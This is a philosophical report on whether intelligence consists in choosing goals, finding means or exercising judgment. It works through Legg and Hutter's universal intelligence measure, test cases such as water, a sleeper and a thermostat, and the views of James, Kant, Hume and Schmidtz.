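# Whether intelligence lies in choosing goals, choosing means or exercising judgment

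## The question, its terms and six test cases

Intelligence is what people mean when they call a person clever, an animal resourceful or a machine smart. Psychologists have tested for it for more than a century, and biologists, philosophers and computer scientists also use the word, but they have never agreed on a definition. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy, drawn from dictionaries, psychology and AI research.

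Many of the seventy definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection overlap. AI researchers mostly define intelligence by success at reaching goals, and Legg and Hutter's own definition is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The collection also includes an older idea from the French psychologist Alfred Binet, who wrote in 1905 that the fundamental faculty in intelligence is judgment, or good sense. The idea that an intelligent agent sets its own goals, which is behind the old complaint that machines only do what people tell them, usually appears as one ingredient among several. Coelho Mollo's *Intelligent Behaviour* finds four features that recur in the literature: generality, flexibility, learning from past dealings with the world, and forming and pursuing goals that suit the circumstances.

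Whether intelligence lies in choosing goals, choosing means or exercising judgment matters mainly when someone must decide whether a particular animal, person or machine is intelligent, and what in its conduct shows it.

### A hungry traveller

A hungry traveller arrives on a late train in a town she has never visited. We can introduce the terms with this example alone.

In this report, an agent is anything whose behaviour an observer can describe as acting to bring something about. The definition is loose so that calling something an agent does not settle whether it is intelligent. The traveller is an agent by anyone's definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a very broad sense in which agency is everywhere, because things that enter into causal relations act on one another. Philosophers usually reserve the word for beings that act intentionally, though some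 also recognise simpler agents that have no mental representation of their goals.

A goal, or end, is the state or activity an agent acts to bring about, in this case eating dinner. A final goal is one the agent wants for its own sake and not for what it leads to. Dinner could be a final goal if she loves food. But she may want dinner only so that hunger won't keep her awake before an early meeting. Then she wants dinner for sleep and sleep for the meeting, and her final goal lies further along. A given goal is one the agent did not choose. This one came from her hunger, but it could have come from an employer who told her to find a table for six clients. A machine may get its goals from its maker. Some goals are both given and final. She didn't choose to be hungry, and she may want relief from hunger for no further reason.

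Means are what an agent does or uses to reach a goal, such as walking towards the lights, asking the hotel porter or reading the menus in the windows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), someone is instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. The reasoning that does this, instrumental reason, does not assess the ends, so it would work just as well for an agent who was looking for a fight.

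Judgment is deciding what a particular case calls for when no rule already settles it. A traveller who follows the rule "eat at the nearest place that is open" needs a map and a clock but very little judgment. She needs more if the nearest place is empty at eight in the evening, the crowded one has a long queue, and the porter recommends a restaurant his cousin owns. She knows no rule for how much the empty room or the porter's family connection should count, so she has to weigh them for this town and this evening. She can also exercise judgment about the goal, by asking whether dinner is worth the trouble when she has a sandwich in her bag.

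The rival definitions can now go into a sentence each.

- On the goal definition, an agent is intelligent if it picks its own goals.
- On the means definition, an agent is intelligent if it finds good ways to reach the goals it has, wherever they came from.
- On the judgment definition, an agent is intelligent if it exercises judgment, whatever the judgment is about.

The three definitions can give different answers about the same person. Suppose the traveller is hungry, goes by habit to the top-rated restaurant within five minutes' walk, and eats very well. Her means were good, but her goal came from hunger and her choice of restaurant from habit, so her conduct shows no intelligence on the other two definitions. If she instead thinks hard about the empty room and the cousin, picks the cousin, and gets a dreadful meal, she has exercised judgment but her means have failed. If she decides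 on a whim to give up dinner and see the cathedral by moonlight, then walks for an hour in the wrong direction, she has chosen her own goal but shown neither judgment nor good means.

### Threshold and degree

"Is it intelligent?" can mean "Is this the kind of thing that can be intelligent?" or "How intelligent is it?" A threshold condition is what a thing must meet before the second question makes sense, and a measure of degree ranks the things that meet it. Block distinguishes the two in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a philosophical paper on whether behaviour alone can make something intelligent. Block uses "intelligent" to mean something like having thought or reason, and points out that this is not the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another.

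Rabbi Michael Abraham, who writes on philosophy in Hebrew and is a leading source for the judgment definition, distinguishes between having zero of a property and being something to which the property doesn't apply. In his lecture series *Artificial Intelligence*, he tells his students that a point has no length, rather than a length of zero, because length needs at least one dimension. Similarly, someone with closed eyes sees black, while a person blind from birth does not see at all. He thinks the concept of intelligence doesn't apply to some things in the same way, so it is a mistake even to say they have very little of it.

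In the readers' comments under the column *What Is Intelligence?*, Abraham says an agent needs judgment to count as intelligent at all, but how intelligent it is depends only on how correctly, quickly and efficiently it solves problems. One person can therefore hold both the judgment definition and the means definition. Some of the disagreement over what intelligence "really" is disappears once people say whether they are defining what makes an agent intelligent or what makes one agent more intelligent than another.

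Often they don't say, and the same comment thread, from November 2016, is a typical example of what happens then. A reader called Shachar proposed scoring creatures on the breadth and depth of their learning and problem-solving, and probably on consciousness too. He gave water a zero and an ant a little more. Abraham answered that he had asked whether water has any intelligence, and Shachar had told him how much. Shachar replied that anything below a cut-off score was not intelligent. Abraham said this was still an answer about how much. After about a week, he wrote that they would not resolve the dispute there.

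Abraham thought Shachar kept confusing the two questions. That seems a little unfair, since Shachar did eventually state a threshold. They disagreed about whether a threshold can be a point on the scale that measures degree or has to be a different kind of condition. Neither could win that argument by describing more clearly what water or ants do, because they hardly differed about that. Such disputes stall because people keep offering evidence about how well something performs to someone who has asked whether it counts as intelligent at all.

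Coelho Mollo defends Shachar's side more carefully. He also favours a threshold, though a vague one, somewhere on the scales of generality and flexibility. He contrasts this with a "liberal" view, on which nearly every organism and artificial system has some intelligence, though most have little. He objects that the liberal view makes the word "intelligence" useless to scientists. They can already call a bacterium cognitive in a broad sense, and adding that it has a low level of intelligence tells them nothing new. If the liberals then draw further lines to mark off the interesting cases, they have reintroduced a threshold.

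A recent proposal goes further than the liberals. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, assigns a number to every physical system, the logarithm of how many independent outputs it can produce divided by the length of its full description:

I = log N / C

Outputs are independent when neither helps to predict the other. A single logic gate has two independent outputs and takes about four bits to describe, so its intelligence is about log₂(2)/4, or 1/4. A river has barely more than one. If its bed is tilted from 30 degrees to 31, it behaves almost exactly as its behaviour at 30 would predict. N is therefore about 1, and both its logarithm and the river's intelligence are about 0. Choi counts this as a merit, comparing intelligence to temperature, which everything has to some degree.

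Yet Choi, whose scale has rivers at the bottom, also draws a distinction of kind. A system *knows* a domain, in Choi's sense, if its description stays the same length while the number of independent outputs grows without limit. A short program that multiplies numbers of any size meets this condition, but a circuit that adds numbers does not, however reliable it is, because longer numbers need more gates. An assessor who uses such a scale will therefore have to say whether a system's position on the scale or the distinction of kind answers the question.

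### Six cases

Six cases recur in this report, and it is best to know them before reading what people conclude from them. Four of them, the water, the sleeper, the footballer and the program, come from Abraham's column and its comments.

- Water runs downhill. Whatever the ground is like, it finds a way round the obstacles.
- A sleeper's hand moves across a page and happens to write out a correct solution to a hard equation.
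- A thermostat turns the heating on when the room gets colder than the set temperature, and off again when the room is warm enough.
- A hungry rat presses a lever, and food drops into the cage. It has learned that this happens.
- A footballer, with a defender closing in, plays a perfect pass in a split second.
- A program solves a problem that somebody else set, running on instructions or training that somebody else supplied.

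### What can count against a definition

An odd answer about one of the six cases may not refute a definition. Legg and Hutter doubt that any definition is objectively correct, though they think some are clearly more precise and more general than others. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, draws a similar view from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced the problem when he tried to define probability. Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a loose everyday concept with an exact one. He thought it made no good sense to ask whether an explication is right or wrong, only whether it is satisfactory and whether it is more satisfactory than the alternatives.

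Carnap required the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful for stating general laws, and as simple as the other three requirements allow. Chen's example of failure is to define intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres. This definition is exact and simple, but it has nothing to do with what people meant by the word. The new concept can still differ somewhat from the old one. People once counted whales as fish, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales because it was more useful to them, and it still fits most of what people had called fish. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, applies much the same four requirements to definitions in that field.

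Someone assessing particular agents can judge a definition by whether it agrees with the verdicts people are surest of, treats similar cases alike, and is usable.

Writers differ most over how much the verdicts on cases should count. Coelho Mollo gives intuitions about cases little or no weight and asks what notion of intelligence would help the sciences. He wants one that favours no species, origin or mechanism in advance, serves some purpose that "cognition" and "rationality" don't already serve, and stays fairly close to how researchers use the word. Abraham starts from the cases. He complains that psychologists who believe in "multiple intelligences" (musical, bodily, emotional and so on) drew up a list of features from people everyone agreed were intelligent, then found that the list also fitted talents nobody had called intelligence. They kept the list anyway and stopped relying on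 that agreement, whereas Abraham thinks the fit with those other talents showed that the list was wrong.

But Abraham departs from common opinion too. He says that babies have no intelligence, and Shachar was surely right that most people would disagree. Probably no definition fits everything people are inclined to say. The sleeper seems a reliable test, since even Coelho Mollo, who distrusts intuitions, excludes one-off successes due entirely to luck. Water is nearly as reliable, though Choi's answer is "hardly any" and Abraham's is "none". Getting either case badly wrong is a serious problem for a definition. People already disagree about the rat and the footballer, so an unwelcome answer there is weaker evidence against a definition.

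Much then depends on consistency. If an assessor dismisses the thermostat because its maker fixed its responses in advance, the assessor must either dismiss anything else whose responses somebody or something fixed in advance, or find a better reason. A definition also has to be useful, which means that the assessor can find out whether it applies. Abraham admits that this is harder with the judgment definition. Anyone can see that Einstein solved problems, but Abraham says people only assume that he exercised judgment in solving them, as they do with everybody else.

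### The order of the questions

An assessor who wants to apply any of this will meet the questions in roughly the following order.

1. How does one measure success, and at what goal?
2. Did the agent choose that goal?
3. Did it choose the means?
4. Was the choice an act of judgment, or did the agent follow a rule?
5. Does judgment need freedom, in the sense that prior causes do not fix its outcome?
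6. Whose judgment was it?

The goal comes in at the start because intelligence can't be assessed without one. People praise the intelligence of the pianist Alfred Brendel's playing, for example. In *On the three faces of intelligence*, Gardner (2002), the psychologist behind the theory of multiple intelligences, argues that nobody can say whether a performance is intelligent without some idea of what the performer was trying to do, what choices the music left open and what the people involved value. With that information, a listener can dislike the performance and still call it intelligent.

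The last question is easy to overlook because it seldom comes up with people. It does come up if the traveller simply goes where the porter sends her. The dinner may be excellent and chosen with good judgment, but the judgment could be the porter's. If she decided to trust him, she gets credit for that decision.

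## Measuring intelligence by success at a goal

The simplest way to find out whether an agent is intelligent is to give it a goal and see how well it does. Psychologists do this with test questions, and animal researchers do it with food. Legg and Hutter define intelligence entirely by success, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) turned this definition into a formula, which shows exactly what a definition of this kind counts and what it leaves out.

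### The formula

At each turn, an agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the agent's situation now is. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guesses are the actions, the fallen coins are the observation, and the money is the reward. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a few rounds and change the guess.

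The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and that never pays out more than 1 in total.

V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, averaged over everything that might happen. The limit of 1 on this total forces a choice about how much early reward counts against late reward. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, before it finds a way to earn 1. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the explorer leads by about 936 to 900, so any ranking of the two depends on that choice. Legg and Hutter build it into each environment, since a limited total has to be spread over time in some way.

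K is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print it, whereas a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of K halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but its next value is 58, which would be marked wrong.

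A toy case with only two environments shows how the parts fit together.

| Environment | Weight | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler (K = 2) | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| More complex (K = 3) | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Score** | | **0.250** | **0.225** |

A's score is 0.9/4 + 0.2/8 = 0.25, and B's is 0.5/4 + 0.8/8 = 0.225. B collects more total reward, 1.3 against 1.1, but A ranks higher because it did better in the simpler environment, which has more weight.

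The full sum gives much more weight to simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a K above 100, yet the few at or below 100 almost completely determine an agent's score. The ranking can also depend on the programming language used to measure K. If another language described the second environment in two bits as well, both weights would be 1/4 and B would score higher, by 0.325 to 0.275. Legg and Hutter admit this, though they expect the effect to be small for very capable agents and simple languages.

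No one can calculate an exact score either, because no program can compute K in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a practical substitute that tests agents on randomly sampled programs in one very simple language. Small changes to that language had little effect on the results, which is encouraging, but the evidence covers only that language and close variants of it.

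The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random comes last, unless another agent is trying to fail. A basic learner, which keeps a table of the action that brought the most reward after each observation, ranks higher. The learner does better still with a longer memory, and better again if it can look two steps ahead. It will then climb a playground slide even though climbing brings no reward, because sliding down brings more than resting at the bottom. The chess computer Deep Blue ranks below even the basic learner, because chess is one complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can't do anything in the others.

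The reward comes with the environment, so whoever designs the environment sets the goal, and every goal in the formula is what this report calls a given goal. In a narrow sense every agent has the same goal, to collect reward, but what it must do to collect it varies from one environment to the next. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, compare this with training an animal by giving it treats. The choice of goal can also change which agent counts as most intelligent. Legg and Hutter remark that if success meant having the most offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

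The formula doesn't depend on how the agent decides, which Legg and Hutter leave "completely open". The agent could be a learning program, a person pressing buttons or a routine that prints the digits of a square root. Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table, and argued that it would have no intelligence. Legg and Hutter answer that they "simply do not care" how such a machine works, provided it succeeds across a huge range of problems. Likewise, understanding, consciousness and free will matter to them only if they measurably affect performance. This is reasonable for people who want to build machines that work, but someone who asked whether the machine was intelligent may feel that Legg and Hutter have answered a different question.

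### Does water solve equations?

Abraham thinks AI researchers have measured intelligence by success at a goal, and he uses flowing water to show the problem he sees with this. Physicists describe water's motion with the Navier–Stokes equations, which he says they cannot solve in any nontrivial case, yet water always moves as the equations require. If intelligence is skill at solving hard problems, water is far more intelligent than the most gifted physicist. So is a rock, because its particles obey equations of quantum theory that nobody can work through in detail.

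Nobody believes that water is intelligent. Abraham concludes that water fails the threshold condition for intelligence, and that the condition can't be success at solving problems. He thinks the condition requires free judgment, but the example of water isn't enough to support that inference.

A mathematician Abraham knew objected that water solves only one problem, whereas intelligence handles many kinds. Abraham replied that this is only a difference of quantity, so the mathematician would still have to credit water with very high but narrow intelligence. He also denied that the problem was narrow, because flow in a bathtub is a different problem from flow in a river or an ocean, and it changes again with the temperature, the pressure or a whale swimming through.

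The mathematician's objection is more or less the reason Deep Blue scores badly on Legg and Hutter's formula, and water would score badly too. The bathtub and the ocean are not a wide range of environments in their sense. Water succeeds in both only because Abraham has made "moving as water moves" the goal. In Legg and Hutter's environments, what earns the reward also varies, and water would never earn a reward for flowing uphill. Its score across all the environments would be close to that of an agent that can't learn anything, so the reply about bathtubs fails.

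His point about quantity still holds, though. Water's score would be low but not zero, because some environments give rewards whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter say that their definition applies to systems that handle information in order to achieve goals. That condition could exclude water, but it appears only in the text around the formula.

A more basic problem with the argument is that water may not be solving anything. Someone who solves an equation produces an answer, such as a formula or a forecast of where the water will be at noon, while water only moves. Scientific American explains that, given the position and velocity of every droplet in a river at one moment, the conservation laws for energy and momentum govern what happens next. Physicists use the equations to write those laws down. A person who falls off a ladder also moves as the equations of motion require, but nobody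 takes the fall as a sign of skill.

An answer can also be wrong, and it is hard to see how water could flow wrongly. Mathematicians long wondered whether the Navier–Stokes equations have solutions that "blow up", meaning that they produce infinities or other physically impossible quantities (Brown University, 2026). *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* (Freiberger, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that one of its systems had solved the problem. No real river reaches infinite speed, even if the equations allow it. If a river ever met the conditions for a blow-up, people would say that the equations had stopped describing the water, not that the water had made a mistake.

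Abraham exaggerated how helpless physicists are. The equations have long been good enough to model water in pipes, as Physics World's *Neural networks discover unstable singularities in fluid systems* notes. His argument doesn't depend on the exaggeration, since water would be no more intelligent if its equations were easy.

Abraham could accept the distinction between solving and obeying, and then argue that computers also only obey. But the distinction alone doesn't show that computers can't solve problems. A physicist's brain presumably obeys physical laws while the physicist solves equations, so obeying laws doesn't rule out solving problems, unless he is right that judgment isn't governed by such laws.

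### The sleeper and dumb luck

A sleeper whose hand happens to write out a correct solution has produced an answer, so the distinction between solving and obeying doesn't exclude him. Abraham says this doesn't show the slightest shred of intelligence, even if the solution had escaped Einstein. That seems right, but it counts against Legg and Hutter less than one might expect.

Legg and Hutter give a similar case. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note a sensible player has learned to say yes every time, but the man will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A dim player who never spotted the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter call this "dumb luck", and they hold that an intelligent agent does what it should expect to work, whether or not it succeeds. The sleeper is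 a problem for anyone who judges by a single result, but their formula averages over many environments and over everything that might happen in each, so one fluke adds almost nothing to an agent's score. If the sleeper's hand faced a thousand other equations, it would almost certainly solve none of them.

Abraham challenged his readers to find a definition that excludes both water and the sleeper without relying on free judgment. One reader, a brain researcher, replied that the sleeper is an intelligent being but that no intelligent computation moves his hand. An intelligent computation would, among other things, consistently predict what is coming, using a representation much simpler than its input. Water does not do this. The answer was only a sketch, but it was the kind Abraham had asked for, and he responded by attacking the reader's determinism instead.

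### Romeo and the iron filings

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James asked how people tell an intelligent performance from a mechanical one, and compared iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card for ever and never go round its edge. Romeo is drawn to Juliet as the filings are to the magnet, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs over it or finds another way to reach her.

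Air bubbles rise mechanically through a pail of water. If an upturned jar of water is above them, they lodge under its bottom and stay there, although moving down a little towards the rim would free them. A frog in the same position also starts by swimming straight up, but when it meets the glass it explores, swims down again and comes out under the rim. James sums up the contrast as "the fixed end, the varying means". When conditions change, an intelligent agent changes what it does and still reaches its goal, whereas a lifeless thing ends up somewhere else.

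Water fails this test even though it flows around rocks, because it takes a way round only where that way is also downhill. Water in a hollow just above a deep valley will stay there, even if climbing a few centimetres would let it fall a hundred metres. This is hard to explain if water has the goal of reaching the sea.

The sleeper also fails, because his hand's movements were not directed at a solution. His hand would make the same movements if someone changed the equation or slid the paper out from under it.

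James's test therefore excludes both of Abraham's cases. As Abraham wanted, it counts them as having no intelligence, rather than a little. The filings, for instance, don't vary their means at all. This result doesn't depend on whether Romeo's choice was free. Abraham would probably say that the frog, like the birds he discusses, acts from an innate structure it never chose, and so isn't intelligent either. He may be right, but he would need a separate argument about frogs to show it.

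The test's weakness is that it may count too much behavior as intelligent. James reports that when experimenters put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wiped it off. After they amputated that foot, the frog would often use the left one. Pflüger and Lewes argued that mere machinery could not do this, since pulling the right trigger of a shotgun doesn't fire the left barrel when the right one is empty. The physiologist Goltz found that frogs without cerebral hemispheres would often still find their way out from under a glass bell. James cites these writers because they all relied on the same principle, and he doesn't say whether they read their evidence correctly. Many people who would readily call Romeo intelligent will hesitate to say the same of a headless frog.

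Machines also give reason to doubt that reaching a fixed end by different means is enough for intelligence. An ordinary thermostat has a fixed end but only one means, so if the boiler breaks, it keeps signalling for heat. An electrician could add a second heater that starts whenever the first one fails. The system would then reach the same end by another route, but it would be odd to say that this had made it intelligent. Requiring more backup heaters doesn't help much. The system still seems to lack anything that works out what to do when a heater fails, because the electrician has already done that.

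James thinks that in an intelligent agent, the idea of a goal not yet reached helps to produce the action. He also quotes the German writer Liebmann, who pointed out that a slow clock follows the laws of mechanics just as an accurate one does and never corrects itself, whereas a man who says "twice four are two" notices his mistake. Requiring an idea of the goal would exclude the thermostat and perhaps the headless frog. But it also makes the test harder to use, because an observer who sees a frog change course can't see whether it has an idea of the surface.

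### Reading a score

An assessor who already has some reason to think an agent is intelligent can learn a good deal from how well it does, but only by comparing that with what an idle or random agent would have achieved. Legg and Hutter imagine an enormously complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so every agent succeeds completely. The same comparison can change how one reads the toy case above. If an agent that does nothing scores 0.5 in the simpler environment, B's 0.5 there is no evidence of intelligence, and A's 0.9 is only 0.4 better than doing nothing.

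Changing the task also helps measure intelligence. Legg and Hutter observe that if someone altered the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it. You can't see that difference from a single impressive result, however hard the problem was. James's test refines this approach by keeping the goal the same and blocking the usual way of reaching it.

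A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the agent may not have been pursuing the tester's goal. A rat that ignores a lever may not have learned what the lever does, or it may not be hungry. Testers can't explain a task to a rat, so they teach it with rewards, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this mixes up solving the task with finding out what the task is. The test may also suit the tester's senses better than the animal's. Rats, for example, learn some relationships much more easily by smell. The same problem of unknown goals arises with people. If travellers are scored on whether they find dinner, one who skips dinner to see a cathedral gets the same score as one who wanted dinner and got lost.

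The formula can't distinguish between those two travellers, because it doesn't include goals that come from the agent. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that in people the reward is internal, like the pain of touching something hot, and they say that the most accurate framework would have a goal system separate from both the agent and the environment. For simplicity, they leave the reward in the environment. They can't let the agent control its reward completely, because it could then give itself the maximum forever and get a perfect score without doing anything else.

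## Whether choosing goals shows intelligence

An agent that can choose its own goals can always succeed, like an agent that controls its own reward, because it can choose whatever it was going to do anyway. A man who gets on the wrong train can decide that he wanted to see the other town, and he will then have achieved his goal. So the mere act of choosing a goal doesn't show intelligence. A program that draws a goal at random from a list of a thousand has in some sense picked its own goal, but nobody would call it more intelligent than a program with only one goal.

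Choosing a goal shows intelligence only if the agent could choose badly and something it knows or notices helps it avoid doing so. A traveller who skips dinner on a whim to see the cathedral by moonlight doesn't meet this condition. She would meet it if she had remembered that scaffolding was going up the next day and that she would probably never come back, and had decided that the sight was worth missing dinner.

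The goal also has to be final, meaning that she wants it for its own sake. If her goal is to find a taxi rank because a taxi will get her to the restaurant, her choice is good or bad depending on whether it gets her dinner. Everyone agrees that people can show intelligence in choices like that, and the means definition already covers them. The goal definition adds something only if people can also show intelligence in choosing final goals.

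### Setting ends

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant wrote that the power to set ends distinguishes rational beings from the rest of nature. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he made the power to set any end whatsoever the mark of humanity as opposed to animality. On his view, inclinations determine what an animal does, but a person has to adopt the object of an inclination before it becomes her end. Kant also held that nobody else can do this for her. An employer can make an employee look for a table for six, for example, but can't make her adopt feeding the clients as her own end.

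Setting an end, in this sense, can mean adopting a goal one didn't invent. The traveller's goal of dinner came from her hunger, but she can still make it her own. An assessor would find this hard to detect, since a traveller who has adopted the goal and one who merely follows her hunger will walk to the same restaurant. The difference appears only if she sometimes decides not to act on her hunger.

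Kant used the ability to set goals to explain what makes a being rational and worthy of respect, not to measure cleverness. Someone who sets herself one foolish goal after another has this ability in full. So his view supports at most the claim that a being must be able to choose goals to count as intelligent.

The philosopher Aurel Kolnai titled a 1962 paper *Deliberation Is of Ends*, contradicting Aristotle's claim that people deliberate about means and not ends. For Kolnai, finding the means to a fixed end is a technical question, and real deliberation begins when a person has to weigh ends against one another. Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, places Kolnai with Bernard Williams among those who think that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends, because they regard reasoning about means as a kind of reasoning about facts.

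The traveller's evening shows why this view is attractive. The porter can tell her which restaurants are open and how long the walk takes, but not whether a good dinner is worth losing an hour's sleep before her meeting. Factual questions also tend to lead to questions about what matters, because nearly every means requires giving up something the agent cares about. If the quickest way to the restaurant is a taxi, she has to decide how much she minds spending the money.

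But getting from deliberation to intelligence takes a further step. If Kolnai is right, an agent with a single goal never really deliberates, yet it might still be brilliant, because technical questions can be extremely hard. Engineers needed intelligence to work out how to land a probe on a comet, even though a committee had fixed their goal years before.

David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas made a similar criticism of AI research in *Open Ended Intelligence* (2017). They object to defining intelligence as competence at achieving goals or solving problems that somebody has set in advance. An intelligence confined to given goals, they argue, is not fully general, and they would rather use the word for the open-ended process in which agents and their goals form.

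An agent could score very well on Legg and Hutter's formula without ever having to decide what to pursue. This omission matters because people often hand over a task before anyone has settled the goal. A client who asks an architect for "somewhere nice to live" needs help working out what she wants, as well as a building.

Yet an agent that could pursue any goal anyone gave it would have a very wide range of abilities, arguably wider than that of a person who chooses a single vocation and is good at nothing else. Weinbaum and Veitas can call such an agent less than fully general only if an intelligence ought to be able to choose goals, which their opponents deny.

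### Reason as a gun for hire

David Hume wrote in 1739 that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* traces to him the modern view that people can reason about how to reach their ends but not about what their ends should be. Hume thought that reason discovers facts and the relations between ideas, and that these discoveries move only people who already want something. He concluded that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, because someone with that preference need not be mistaken about any fact.

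Fehige's *Instrumentalism* (2001) defines instrumentalism as the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational, but our ends can't. Bertrand Russell said that reason "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends", a line that Schmidtz's *Choosing Ends* (2008) quotes in order to disagree with it. In *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), Herbert Simon, an economist who helped to found AI research, called reason "wholly instrumental" and compared it to a gun for hire, which people can use for any goal, good or bad.

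If reason can't assess final goals, and intelligence is skill in reasoning, then nobody shows intelligence by choosing one final goal over another. This argument supports the means definition of intelligence.

The doctrine rests on a regress, which Hume illustrated with a man who exercises. If you ask him why he exercises, he will say that he wants to stay healthy. If you ask why he wants that, he will say that sickness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he can't give a reason, and Hume thought he didn't need one.

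1. An agent that prefers one final goal to another either uses some standard to compare them or uses none.
2. If it uses a standard, it prefers the goal that does better by that standard. The standard then looks like a further goal, and the goal it picked looks like a means.
3. The same question arises about how the agent came by the standard.
4. Wherever the agent used no standard, its choice was arbitrary, and no more intelligent than tossing a coin.

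If the traveller chooses between dinner and the cathedral by asking which she will enjoy more, her goal is enjoyment, and dinner and the cathedral are means to it. If she can't compare them and goes to the cathedral anyway, her choice is no more reasoned than a coin toss. *Value incommensurability* (1994), a chapter in a book on practical reasoning about final ends, describes the same dilemma in terms of measurement. If values share a common measure, the agent should maximise whatever it measures, and so takes that end for granted. If they don't, rational deliberation often seems impossible.

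The argument is less damaging than it looks, because a standard for choosing goals needn't be another goal. The traveller may lose interest in the cathedral when she learns that it was built in 1962 and isn't medieval, as she had thought. She may also give up the visit because it would mean losing sleep, which she wants more. In the first case her goal rested on a false belief, and in the second it conflicted with another goal. She can care about whether her goals have these faults without treating the cathedral as a means to true belief or consistency.

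Humeans can accept that people use reason to revise particular final goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how they let an agent criticise one goal in the light of the rest, as when someone cuts down on leisure because professional success matters more to her. Many Humeans would also discount a desire that depends on a factual mistake. But on their view, people can't set aside all their goals at once and assess the whole set.

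The regress is also a problem for the means definition. "Take the means that your ends require" is itself a standard, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is supposed to bind people whether or not they want to follow it. Someone who rejects all standards for goals because nothing further supports them should reject this one too, and Hume himself may have rejected it. If an agent can show intelligence in finding means even though nothing further supports the demand to find them, it isn't clear why the same couldn't be true of choosing goals.

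Finally, the argument assumes that a choice is arbitrary if no standard settles it. This is true of a coin toss, but anyone who defines intelligence as exercising judgment has to deny that it is always true of people's choices, because otherwise judging would be no different from guessing.

### Kate chooses a career

David Schmidtz concedes nearly everything to the Humeans but still argues that people can choose final goals rationally. He relies only on ordinary means-end reasoning but adds a kind of end that the Humeans overlooked.

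Schmidtz gives the example of Kate, a teenager who wants to do something with her life but has no idea what. She wants a career, and therefore wants to have the goals that come with one. Eventually she settles on surgery, goes to medical school and comes to value being a surgeon for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her teenage goal a *maieutic* end because she achieves it by giving birth to other ends. The word refers to midwifery, to which people compared Socrates' teaching. Looking for a spouse or a university subject is similar.

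Schmidtz argues that Kate's reasons for choosing surgery as a goal may differ from her reasons for pursuing it afterwards. This is his reply to the objection that surgery is only an instrumental goal, a way to get the career she wanted. He says, for example, that he may have cultivated a love of writing partly because good things happen to people who love to write, including jobs at research universities. It doesn't follow that he now writes for the sake of the job, and he thinks he could still want to write after he retired.

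The test for the difference is to take away the original reason. If Kate had become a surgeon purely for the prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason left to operate. But once she has settled on surgery, she no longer has the goal of settling on a career, yet she keeps operating. She would have that goal again only if she tired of surgery and wanted something new.

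Schmidtz also tries to show that the chain of reasons need not end in a goal Kate simply finds herself with. In wanting a career and a spouse, she wants something to live for. People need this partly because their will to survive weakens without it, and survival is a biologically given goal. But once Kate has her patients and her husband, she also wants to survive for the sake of her life with them, so survival becomes a means to the goals it led her to look for. The reasoning is then circular, but Schmidtz thinks this is harmless. He compares the starting point to a launching pad, which a rocket leaves behind, rather than to the foundations of a building.

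Kate's decision can count as a choice of goals or as a choice of means, depending on which part of it one looks at. Schmidtz says that final ends can be rational as choices, but not as ends in themselves. When Kate saw that a career in surgery would give her something to live for, she used skill at finding means to reach an unusual goal, that of having something to live for, and a Humean can accept the whole story. But she chose a final goal this way, and the standard she used to choose it was different from the goal she went on to pursue, which the regress argument ruled out. So an assessor who defines intelligence as skill at choosing means still has a reason to look at how an agent came by its final goals.

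The account is weaker at explaining why Kate should prefer one career to another, since any career would satisfy her wish to have one. Schmidtz therefore adds other standards. Kate's friends find her jazz guitar playing intolerable, whereas surgery suits her talents, is difficult without being overwhelming, and makes other people depend on her. But he says that wanting to be good at what we do is a goal we simply have, so the comparison still rests partly on a goal Kate didn't choose. His most general standard is how much a goal gives someone to live for, which he admits depends partly on how important the pursuit feels to that person.

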